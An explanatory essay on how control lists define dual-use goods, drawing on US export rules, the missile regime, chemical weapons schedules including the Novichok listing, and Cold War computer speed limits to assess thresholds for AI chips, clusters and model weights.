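# Control lists for AI: defining chips, computing clusters and model weights by technical parameters

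## What a control list is and what makes one good

A control list is a published list of items whose transfer, production or use requires a government's permission or must at least be declared to it. Governments write them mostly for goods with a civilian market that an army or weapons programme could also use. They identify these goods by technical properties, such as a chemical's structure or a computer's speed. In October 2022 the United States began listing advanced AI chips this way, and officials and researchers have since tried to extend the method to chip factories, computing clusters and trained AI models.

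The usual term for such goods is "dual-use". *Part 730* of the US Export Administration Regulations defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. The regulations come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces dual-use export rules. By that definition, lorries and laptops are both dual-use. Being dual-use is a reason for a government to consider controlling an item, but whoever writes the list still has to decide which dual-use items to control. Only a relatively small share of US exports needs a licence application, because many items are on no list, need a licence only for a few countries, or qualify for an exception.

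### Lists and their alternatives

The bluntest alternative to a list is a ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as summarised in an EU export regulation (European Union, 2019), prohibits states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. A ban suits an item that nobody has a legitimate reason to own. Most of the chemicals used to make these weapons also have legitimate uses, so the treaty covers them with a tiered list.

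An end-use control is a rule triggered by what an item will be used for or who will use it, whether or not the item is on a list. In 2003 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for dual-use export controls, agreed on one for countries under an arms embargo (*Comp. of Best Practice Documents*, 2018). It requires an exporter to get authorisation for unlisted dual-use goods once the authorities have told him that the buyer may intend them for a military end-use. An exporter who already knows this must tell the authorities. Each state defines "military end-use" for itself. Such a rule can cover almost any product, but it depends on information about the buyer, because an exporter who neither knows nor has been told of a possible military end-use may ship unlisted goods without authorisation.

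Named-party lists restrict exports by customer rather than by product. The US Entity List, for example, names foreign companies and institutions to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. Exporters can easily check a name, but a listed company can set up a new company under a different name without much difficulty.

A government can also name the product itself. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The order was clear about which models it covered, but officials would have to write another to cover an equally capable model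 from a different company, or one released the next year.

Real systems mix these methods. A US exporter may need a licence because the item is listed and requires one for that destination, because of the end use or end user, or because the country is under embargo, as Cuba is. Separate orders bar dealings with people who have lost their export privileges. The list's particular merit is that exporters can usually work out for themselves whether it requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security defends its long, technical regulations on this ground, arguing that broader, more subjective criteria would leave exporters waiting for officials to interpret them. That is a fair defence, though technical detail doesn't settle every disagreement. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018), a guide to how the international lists change, stresses that companies, regulators, other states and academics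 always read the same list differently.

### A US entry taken apart

Every entry on the US Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Part 738*. The first digit gives one of ten categories, such as materials processing (2), electronics (3) or computers (4). The letter gives one of five product groups: equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) or technology (E). So 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, belongs to electronic equipment, and 4E091, an entry written for AI models, belongs to computer technology. The remaining digits indicate the type of control and distinguish one entry from another.

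Below the heading come the reasons for control. All of 2A000 is on the list for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, and its paragraph b for nuclear nonproliferation as well. Each reason points to a column of the Country Chart, a table with countries down the side and an X wherever an exporter needs a licence. (One of the possible reasons has the code SI, for "Significant Items". It has no connection with "Super Intelligence", which US rules of late 2026 shorten to the same two letters.)

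Suppose an exporter wants to send an item worth $10,000 to Chad, and the item fits paragraph a. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column and none in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough, so the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. The entry offers two exceptions. The first covers shipments worth up to $5,000, so it doesn't apply. The second depends on the destination country, and the exporter has to look up its conditions elsewhere in the regulations. The items themselves are listed at the end of the entry. The sample describes them only as "having x" and "having z", but a real entry gives technical parameters there, and nearly every dispute over AI controls is about what those parameters should be.

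If no exception applies, BIS judges the license application under a review policy that varies by item and destination. In case-by-case review, officials weigh the particulars without presuming an outcome. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant gives them grounds to approve it. For most commercial buyers this is close to a ban, so two countries can face the same list entry but have very different chances of getting the goods.

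In *Part 734* of the rules issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "export" covers sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including electronically. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, known as a "deemed export". A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. The rules also apply to some goods that never enter the United States. With exceptions, they cover a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations. They also cover certain products that a foreign factory makes directly from specified US technology or software, which is very important for chips because factories outside the United States make most of the advanced ones.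 An item that is subject to the rules but matches no entry on the control list is labelled EAR99. BIS can also put an item in a temporary series of entries while it decides on a permanent one.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its criteria

Much of the detail in the US list comes from lists that governments have agreed on together. They negotiate the lists for conventional arms and related dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The WTO counts 42 participating states, which make decisions by consensus and treat them as politically binding. The Arrangement's *Control Lists* page includes Russia, India and the United States among the participants, but not China. By its own account, the Arrangement has only a small secretariat, in Vienna. The states revise the lists at a plenary meeting, most recently in December 2025, and each then puts the changes into national law on its own timetable.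 Because revisions require consensus, any member can block one, which slows updating.

The members have also published their grounds for choosing dual-use items. They adopted these in 1994 and amended them in 2004 and 2005. To qualify, an item must be a major or key element in a country's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. The Wassenaar Arrangement then has its members weigh four further matters:

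- whether the item is available from countries outside the arrangement;
- whether governments can control its export effectively;
- whether anyone can write a clear and objective specification of it;
- whether another regime already controls it, in which case it normally stays off the list.

Foreign availability matters because if an outside supplier sells an equivalent, a control costs the members sales without denying the buyer anything. The list also requires an objective specification, so military importance alone does not get a technology onto it. A skill or a design approach may be very valuable to an army and still not qualify, because nobody can describe it in terms that an exporter or a customs officer could apply. For the more restrictive Sensitive List, the members added that materials and components in general commercial use should be left off.

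Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, names three assumptions behind international export controls: that governments can know whom to target, control the movement of technology across borders, and define the items to be controlled. AI makes each of these somewhat harder, but defining the items has caused the most trouble for the people who draft the rules.

### Chips, clusters and models

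An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Engineers measure the size of a computing job in floating-point operations (FLOP) and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a unit of computing capacity, reaches roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format common in AI work. A cluster is a set of chips, often many thousands, wired together to work on one job. Its usefulness depends heavily on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can pass data to one another.

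Training produces a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a ceiling that often appears in regulatory proposals. One H100 at full speed would need about 317 years for that much arithmetic. Ten thousand would need a little under twelve days, or longer in practice, since chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic needed for training, though a service with many users can keep whole clusters busy.

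A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Unlike a rack of chips, which has to pass through a port or an airport, weights can leave a country over an internet connection. Once a company has published them for anyone to download, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3, there is no shipment left to license.

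### Four tests for a definition

A good control list uses objective parameters, which are properties that two competent people would measure alike without knowing the user's identity or intentions. It also limits over-inclusion, the catching of harmless items, which loses exporters business and overloads licensing officers with routine applications. Under-inclusion, where dangerous items fall outside the definition, can happen when a manufacturer designs a product to sit just below the limit. A threshold that separates harmless items from dangerous ones well when officials publish it may do so badly three years later, either because ordinary products have grown past it or because weaker ones have become dangerous.

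It is hard to do well on all four criteria at once. A higher threshold exempts more ordinary trade but also misses more of the items the list is meant to catch. Extra parameters can define those items more precisely, but they make it harder to check whether an item is covered. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a system able to halt large training runs, prefer FLOP and FLOP/s as the trigger. They accept that memory speed and interconnect bandwidth affect a cluster's real training capacity in ways that FLOP/s doesn't capture, but consider these measures too complex and variable. They also expect better algorithms to make any fixed threshold outdated, so they propose that an expert panel revise it regularly.

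### The missile limits of 300 km and 500 kg

Missile controls, which predate any AI rule, show that a control list can pass one test and fail another. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995) is an insider's account by a US Defense Department official of how the G7 countries negotiated a non-binding arrangement between 1982 and 1987. The stated aim of the regime (MTCR) is to restrict the spread of rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km, and of any system intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

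The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* commit members to a strong presumption of denial for exports of these "Category I" systems, with approval only on rare occasions, and to a ban on exporting the factories that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that systems that fly 300 km with a smaller payload are in Category II, where review is case by case.

The MTCR's range and payload limits are carefully defined, so two engineers with the same drawings should calculate similar figures. The *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the greatest distance the design allows in stable flight, with full tanks, a standard atmosphere and no wind. For drones, it is the one-way distance on the most fuel-efficient flight profile. Operating restrictions and the reach of the data link do not count, so a seller cannot bring a drone under the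 limit by fitting a weak radio. Payload is all the mass carried or delivered that does not serve to keep the vehicle in flight, and the annex lists what this includes for each type of vehicle. Governments must also consider the trade-off between the two figures, since a rocket flies further with a lighter load. For example, a missile advertised at 600 kg and 280 km might well carry 500 kg beyond 300 km.

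The annex works less well where it defines parts by purpose. A part is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use, and very few parts meet that test. "Usable in" covers anything suitable. As an example of the equivalent phrase "capable of", the drafters say that any military-specification memory circuit could operate in a guidance system.

The MTCR's range and payload limits were over-inclusive from the start. The technology of a space launcher is, in the MTCR's words, "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile, so no choice of range and payload could separate the two. Members say they do not mean to impede national space programmes, and they are left to judge each case by its circumstances. Large drones became a bigger problem. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the 1980s benchmark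 was outdated and caught drones that posed no threat of nuclear delivery. Ford was defending a policy that would help American manufacturers, but the technical point is sound, because a slow surveillance aircraft can exceed both limits.

Under-inclusion is easier to overlook. A missile with a range of 290 km falls below both categories regardless of its warhead, and manned aircraft are exempt even though they can carry nuclear bombs. The members address part of this gap through end-use control, under which the strong presumption to deny also covers any missile, listed or not, that a government judges to be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

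The annex of March 2024 still sets the limits at 300 km and 500 kg, and nobody has needed to change them for ballistic missiles. But the United States stopped applying them as written to drones. In July 2020 it began to treat selected Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. It had proposed a similar change in 2018. The Biden administration kept the speed limit, which was in effect a third parameter meant to distinguish surveillance drones from cruise missiles.

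In September 2025 the State Department went further, unilaterally deciding to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft, according to Kuramitsu (2025), *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. A BIS rule that took effect on 13 August 2026 eased additional controls on drones and their components. According to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, one reason was that buyers could by then obtain some of the items anywhere in the world.

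## Chemical schedules: a tiered list of substances

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) sorts chemicals into three schedules, partly by how dangerous they are and partly by how much industry uses them, whereas the missile regime sorts rockets into two categories by what they can do. The treaty opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs it for 193 member states.

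The convention prohibits any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed in a schedule. The schedules only guide declarations and inspections. Part A of each schedule lists toxic chemicals, and Part B lists precursors, the ingredients used to make them.

### Criteria and duties

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists what governments should consider when they assign a chemical to a schedule. For Schedule 1, they ask whether a state has ever developed, made, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. They also ask whether it poses a high risk for some other reason, such as a structure close to that of a chemical already in the schedule, and whether it has little or no peaceful use. Schedule 1 includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, along with mustard gas and ricin.

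Schedule 2 covers chemicals that companies do not produce in large commercial quantities and that pose a significant risk, either because they are toxic or because they are important for making other listed chemicals. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose similar risks but that companies may produce in bulk. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers need large quantities of it.

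Applying these criteria takes judgement, and governments can disagree about how to do it. But once a chemical is listed, a company needs to know only the chemical's structure and the quantity on site to work out its duties. The table gives the main duties, taken from the full text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* and later decisions on mixtures.

| Tier | Sites must declare | Inspections apply | Mixtures exempt from declaration | Transfers abroad |
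|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | All production, except in laboratories making under 100 g a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | At every declared facility | – | Member states only, with 30 days' notice and no onward transfer to a third country |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals | Over 100 kg a year (1 kg for the incapacitating agent BZ) | Over 1 tonne (10 kg for BZ) | Up to 1%, or up to 10% if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold | Member states only |
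| Schedule 2, precursors | Over 1 tonne a year | Over 10 tonnes | Up to 30% | Member states only |
| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes a year | Over 200 tonnes | Up to 30% | Non-members too, with an end-use certificate |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes a year in total, or over 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes in either case | – | No restriction |

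A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must make most of them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. The members had to relax the transfer rules for ordinary use, and since 1999 a laboratory has been able to send up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes without waiting the usual 30 days.

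The thresholds for Schedule 2 cover production, processing (such as mixing) and consumption (turning the chemical into another one). Those for Schedule 3 cover only production, so a factory can buy and use any amount of phosgene without a site declaration. The bottom tier covers plants that make no listed chemical. The treaty leaves out sites that produce only explosives or hydrocarbons, but it still covers a large part of the chemical industry, because a plant that makes a harmless phosphorus compound may have equipment that could make a nerve agent.

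### Thiodiglycol from ink to mustard gas

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it is also a Schedule 2 precursor that chemists can convert into mustard gas. An ink factory that mixes 800 kg of it into its products each year is below the one-tonne threshold and files no declaration. If the factory expands to three tonnes a year, it must declare its location, its owner, how much thiodiglycol it uses and for what purpose. A site that exceeds the threshold in one year must keep declaring for three years.

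At 15 tonnes the factory becomes liable to inspection. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) notes that the declaration thresholds are a tenth of the inspection thresholds, so a growing site will usually have been making declarations for some time before inspectors may visit. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no more than 96 hours. They check that the factory makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that its declared figures are right and that nobody is diverting the thiodiglycol.

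A printing company that buys finished ink containing 20 per cent thiodiglycol has no such duties, because mixtures of up to 30 per cent are exempt. But mustard gas made from that thiodiglycol falls under Schedule 1, whatever schedule its ingredients were in. Sulfur monochloride, another mustard precursor, is in Schedule 3, and a plant can make 25 tonnes of it a year without declaring it.

Ten factories that each used 900 kg of thiodiglycol would file no site declarations, although together they would use nine tonnes. Governments also report national totals under the treaty, but inspectors cannot tell from a total which factory to visit.

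The mixture limits took much longer to settle than the schedules. In 2000 the members agreed on 30 per cent for Schedule 3 and for the precursors in Schedule 2, OPCW records show. They did not agree on limits for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009). Each country then had to change its own rules. More than thirteen years after the guidelines were adopted, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lowered the American threshold to bring it closer to them. In its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), the OPCW was still asking governments whether they had put the 2009 limits into law and, if not, whether they expected to do so in 2026. In the meantime, two factories handling the same mixture could have different duties if they were in different countries.

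### Entries that cover whole families

Many entries name one chemical, while others describe a family by a structural rule. For example, entry 1A1 (Schedule 1, Part A, first item), which includes sarin, specifies a core containing phosphorus and fluorine, with two open positions. One can take any of four small carbon groups, and the other any carbon chain or ring of up to ten carbon atoms.

This covers millions of molecules. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds*, a 2025 review, gives 580,799 possibilities for the larger group, though many of the resulting molecules would be unstable. With four choices for the small group, that makes about 2.3 million members. Entry 1A2, which includes the nerve agent tabun, has two small groups that can pair up in ten ways, which gives about 5.8 million. Entry 1A3, the VX family, has no upper limit because it also covers salts of unspecified size. By comparison,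 governments had declared just 2,236 different scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the CWC.

This prevents anyone from evading the list by making a trivial change to a known agent. A chemist who replaces one of sarin's carbon groups with a slightly longer one still has a Schedule 1 chemical, even if no one has made it before.

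A structural rule also catches harmless related chemicals. Entry 2B4 covers nearly any chemical in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to one small carbon group and no other carbon, so the drafters had to exempt fonofos, an insecticide, by name. Entry 2B11 likewise exempts two amino alcohols with ordinary industrial uses. Such exemptions work only for products the drafters know about. A company that later invents a useful chemical with a structure the rule covers has to accept the declaration requirements or persuade governments to amend the treaty.

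Because entry 2B4 was broad, it also had the unplanned benefit of covering some Novichoks before any government had proposed listing these nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed in secret. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, gives the example of a compound that a 2016 paper described as a Novichok and that already met the 2B4 definition. It was therefore controlled, but under Schedule 2, where the duties are much weaker than those that normally apply to nerve agents.

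Family entries are objective in that two chemists should reach the same answer. But a customs officer who sees an unfamiliar chemical name on an invoice may be unable to classify it, since the name may appear nowhere in the treaty. Stefano Costanzi, a chemist at American University, and colleagues have worked on this problem with cheminformatics, the use of computers to store and compare chemical structures. They annotated the international control lists with structures so that software can check whether a molecule fits a family rule. They have also called for a database that people without chemical training could search. No single tool did this when the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022) described the proposal. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*, a 2026 paper on identifying unknown samples, describes a related problem for laboratories, which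 have no complete list of chemicals to test for because the convention lists classes.

### How the Novichoks joined the list

Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations. To control a chemical by its structure, a government has to disclose that structure. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), the governments did not want to expose their intelligence sources and feared that publishing the structures would help others make the agents. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, later published a set of structures in a memoir. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into the subject in 2011 but could not verify any of the published claims.

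On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess died after a second poisoning that June, when she sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle. Several governments soon called on the OPCW to update Schedule 1, apparently without realising that a member state had to submit a formal proposal first.

An ordinary amendment to the convention is very hard to pass. It needs a special conference, a majority of all members with no vote against, and ratification by every state that voted in favour. The drafters provided a simplified procedure for technical changes, and all changes to the Annex on Chemicals go through it:

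1. A member state submits a proposal, and the OPCW's Director-General evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller group of members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. The recommendation becomes final unless a member objects within another 90 days.
4. If anyone objects, the full conference of members decides.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of the approval.

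The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed listing two families of Novichoks in October 2018. Russia, which denied any part in the poisonings, proposed a package of five items on 30 November. The Council recommended the joint proposal on 14 January 2019; Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. On 25 February the Council rejected the Russian package, mainly because the Director-General had found that the fifth item did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the full conference. Russia suggested merging them, but the three sponsors of the joint proposal refused. Russia then dropped the fifth item, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019.

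The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, twenty-seven months after the Salisbury attack. They were the first change to the schedules since the treaty came into force. This was quick for arms control, and it happened during a bitter dispute between the main parties.

Two of the five Russian items covered the same kinds of molecule as the joint proposal, but they included only seven molecules. Kelle calculates that the joint proposal covered about 300 billion, before counting rings and salts. It left four positions open and allowed up to ten carbon atoms in each, which gives 879 possible chains. Two of the positions can also hold a single hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two chains are attached to the same nitrogen atom and their order doesn't matter, so they can combine in 386,760 ways. The total is therefore 880 × 880 × 386,760.

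Russia objected that some molecules in the broad families, especially those with long chains, might not be very toxic. That may well be right, but it matters little because the Scientific Advisory Board had found no commercial source or current use for any of the families it reviewed. Listing billions of molecules therefore had almost no effect on trade. The harm from listing too much depends on what people sell, not on how many molecules fit the rule, so the same approach would have been reckless for a family that included solvents or medicines.

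The narrower drafting soon caused problems. The new entry 1A15, which came from the Russian package, covers a single Novichok and none of its close relatives. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this would let a weapons programme use unlisted variants. They also noted that the amendment omitted another Novichok family from Mirzayanov's book and many carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents of which it covered only two families. In August 2020, about two months after the amendment took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW identified an agent that combined structural features of 1A15 and another new entry, 1A14, but fitted neither. Using this agent was just as illegal as using sarin, but the Schedule 1 duties did not apply to a facility making it.

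The amendment also did not require states to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia had announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated.

### Molecules and chips

A chemical such as sarin has a fixed structure, so nobody can weaken the molecule by 5 per cent to get it out of Schedule 1. A weapons programme can look for a different molecule instead, as the Navalny case shows, but that takes research, and the new molecule may turn out to be unstable or less toxic. Chips are easier to adapt, because a slightly slower version can fall below the limit and still do nearly the same work.

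A performance threshold, like a family entry, covers products nobody has designed yet. But ordinary processors can exceed the threshold as they improve, so it can interfere with more legitimate trade over time. Entry 1A1 interferes with no more legitimate trade now than it did in 1997, because ordinary chemical products have not become more like nerve agents.

The convention's way of assigning tiers would also fit AI chips badly. Schedule 1 works as a near-ban because its chemicals have almost no peaceful use. Advanced AI chips have an enormous civilian market, which counts against placing them in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2. Their commercial volume would put them in Schedule 3, where the duties are lightest, no matter how dangerous the models trained on them might be. To control chips strictly, a government would have to give commercial use much less weight than the convention's drafters did.

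Quantity thresholds are easier to borrow, and proposed AI treaties similarly set tiers of computing capacity. Inspectors can count chips, just as they can weigh thiodiglycol. They would need to count the stock of chips rather than yearly consumption, because chips can be reused after each training run. The bottom tier is also a useful precedent. Chemical plants declare unlisted products, and a government could likewise require large data centres to register even if they contained no listed chips.

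Splitting a stockpile is a bigger problem for chip controls than for chemical controls. Ten factories with 900 kg of thiodiglycol each would have to ship it to one place to make a large batch of mustard gas, and inspectors or police might notice the lorries. Ten data centres can work on the same model over a network without moving any hardware, provided the connections are fast enough.

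## Speed limits on exported computers from the Cold War to the 2010s

Governments limited exports of fast computers for decades before they added AI chips to their control lists. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed US approval. That became impossible when factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling models such as the IBM PC-XT.

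Supercomputers stayed under export control. Japan was the only serious rival to American manufacturers, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their exports. For seven years they worked from a list that named the ten or so fastest machines. They never published the terms, and manufacturers came to feel that officials' decisions were arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a speed limit, which companies could check for themselves.

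### MTOPS and the rising limit

The limit used a measure called composite theoretical performance, which CoCom had adopted in 1990 and which was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An engineer worked out how many operations each processor could complete in a second, adjusted the figure for word length (the number of bits in each number processed) and combined the results for the whole machine. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit one as two-thirds. The rating was an objective parameter because it could be calculated from the hardware's specifications alone, without running test software.

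However, two computers with the same MTOPS rating could differ greatly in usefulness. The rating leaves out memory size, yet Goodman and colleagues cite a NASA trial in which just over half the programs in a test suite were too big for any of the workstations. The rating also takes little account of how quickly processors can exchange data.

From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 3 had about fifty members, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and tier 4 countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing. The table shows the general limit until 1994 and the tier 3 limit after that. The figures come from Goodman and colleagues, who cite the Federal Register notices; McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006); and two reports titled *Export Controls*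 (2000 and 2002) by the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Agreed with Japan; US definition published in February 1992 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Washington had wanted 2,000, but Japan objected |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian | First limits by country tier |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian | Announced in July, fully in force by February 2000 |
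| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Announced seven months after the previous rise |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | One limit for military and civilian buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tiers 1 and 2 merged |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Justified by a new 32-processor server |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about a decade, and most of the increase came after 1999. In 1991, the year the first MTOPS limit was agreed, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete.

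### The two bounds

Goodman and colleagues argued that a speed limit makes sense only within a certain range. If it is too low, it covers machines that buyers can get anyway, which burdens exporters and discredits the controls. If it is too high, it allows the export of machines needed for an important military application. The argument rests on three premises: some military problems require fast computers, countries of concern have the skills to tackle those problems, and governments can control the computers. If the range's lower bound rises above its upper bound, no limit satisfies all three premises.

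To find the lower bound, the researchers looked for the most powerful computer that governments could no longer keep track of. They considered each machine's size, age and entry price, how many were in use, whether dealers sold it and how easily an owner could upgrade it. In mid-1995 their leading examples were the Silicon Graphics Challenge and the Cray CS6400. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand Challenges, many through dealers. A customer could buy a small version below the legal limit, then add processor boards until the machine was well above the limit, and the manufacturer might never find out.

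The researchers assumed that such machines became uncontrollable two years after they first shipped, once a second-hand market had developed. This gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, which they expected to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They also checked the computers that Russia, China and India had built themselves. By then most, if not all, of these were slower than a good Western workstation with several processors, so they did not raise the bound.

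For the upper bound, the team interviewed people who ran military programs about the smallest machine that would do the job, then looked up its MTOPS rating. The answer often depended on a deadline, since a code-breaking machine that takes a week is of little use if the message is needed tomorrow. The team also used a Defense Department survey of hundreds of other programs. One group of applications, including work on acoustic sensors and radar images, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000.

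These were American figures, and the researchers acknowledged that scientists with poorer computers may write more efficient programs and need less computing power. The interviews also revealed a problem for the traditional case for controls, because nearly all the basic work in nuclear weapons design and code-breaking could already be done on machines below the lower bound.

That left a usable range of roughly 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS in 1995. The government set its limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 at the top of the range, although the study predicted that uncontrollable machines would pass 7,000 in 1997. The study also recommended a review at least once a year. The limit stayed at 7,000 until July 1999.

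The range tends to close over time. Faster products raise the lower bound, while the computing needed for a given military problem falls as programmers find better methods. Only new and more demanding applications raise the upper bound. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found plenty of military applications but had trouble finding any that strongly met all three premises.

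### Clusters of ordinary computers

Both the limit and the lower bound applied to single machines. But a user could connect many ordinary workstations and divide a job among them. No one could control such a cluster, because its parts were on general sale and the software to coordinate them was free on the internet.

In 1995 Goodman and colleagues gave clusters little weight because the networks that joined workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer, in both speed and delay. Clusters of up to about sixteen workstations did well on jobs that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but badly on weather prediction, where each part of the calculation constantly needs results from the others. The researchers therefore based the lower bound on single machines with several processors and called for a separate study of networks.

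In December 2000, GAO reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, about 2.5 times the tier 3 limit for a single machine, which was then 28,000. According to an analysis at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters.

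The Commerce Department's technical advisers considered other measures. They looked at counting processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They rejected electrical power because two equally fast machines could get different scores if one had a larger case. A standard speed test was more promising, though its result depended on the operating system, which an exporter might not know. None of these measures dealt with clusters. Raising the limit to about 70,000 MTOPS, the speed clusters could reach, would have removed the inconsistency but ended control of everything below that speed.

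### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

In August 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer whose faster models exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Under a 1997 law, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above that speed to a tier 3 country, and needed a licence if Commerce or one of three other departments objected within ten days. Customers in Western Europe and Japan could buy the G4 freely. The US government had not classified the G4 as a weapon, although Apple advertised that it had.

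The controls caught an ordinary desktop computer partly because products were changing quickly and the law delayed increases in the notification level. President Clinton had told Congress in July that the level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law required a six-month wait, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain. Apple launched its computer during that wait. The same law delayed part of the August 2000 increase until 2001, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002).

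In 2000 Japan's trade ministry treated Sony's PlayStation 2 as a general-purpose product with possible military uses, mainly because of its fast graphics. According to press reports at the time, the threshold for an export permit was 50,000 yen, more than the price of one console but less than the price of two. Japanese law required a permit but did not ban exports, and Sony was selling the console in America and Europe before the end of the year.

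Consoles could do serious computing, however. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer mostly from about 1,700 PlayStation 3s.

### Did the controls buy time?

The 1997 law also required the president to justify each higher limit for tier 3 by addressing foreign availability, all potential military uses of computers between the old and new limits, and the effect on national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered 22 military applications, although the 1998 study had identified 172 that ran on machines up to the new limit.

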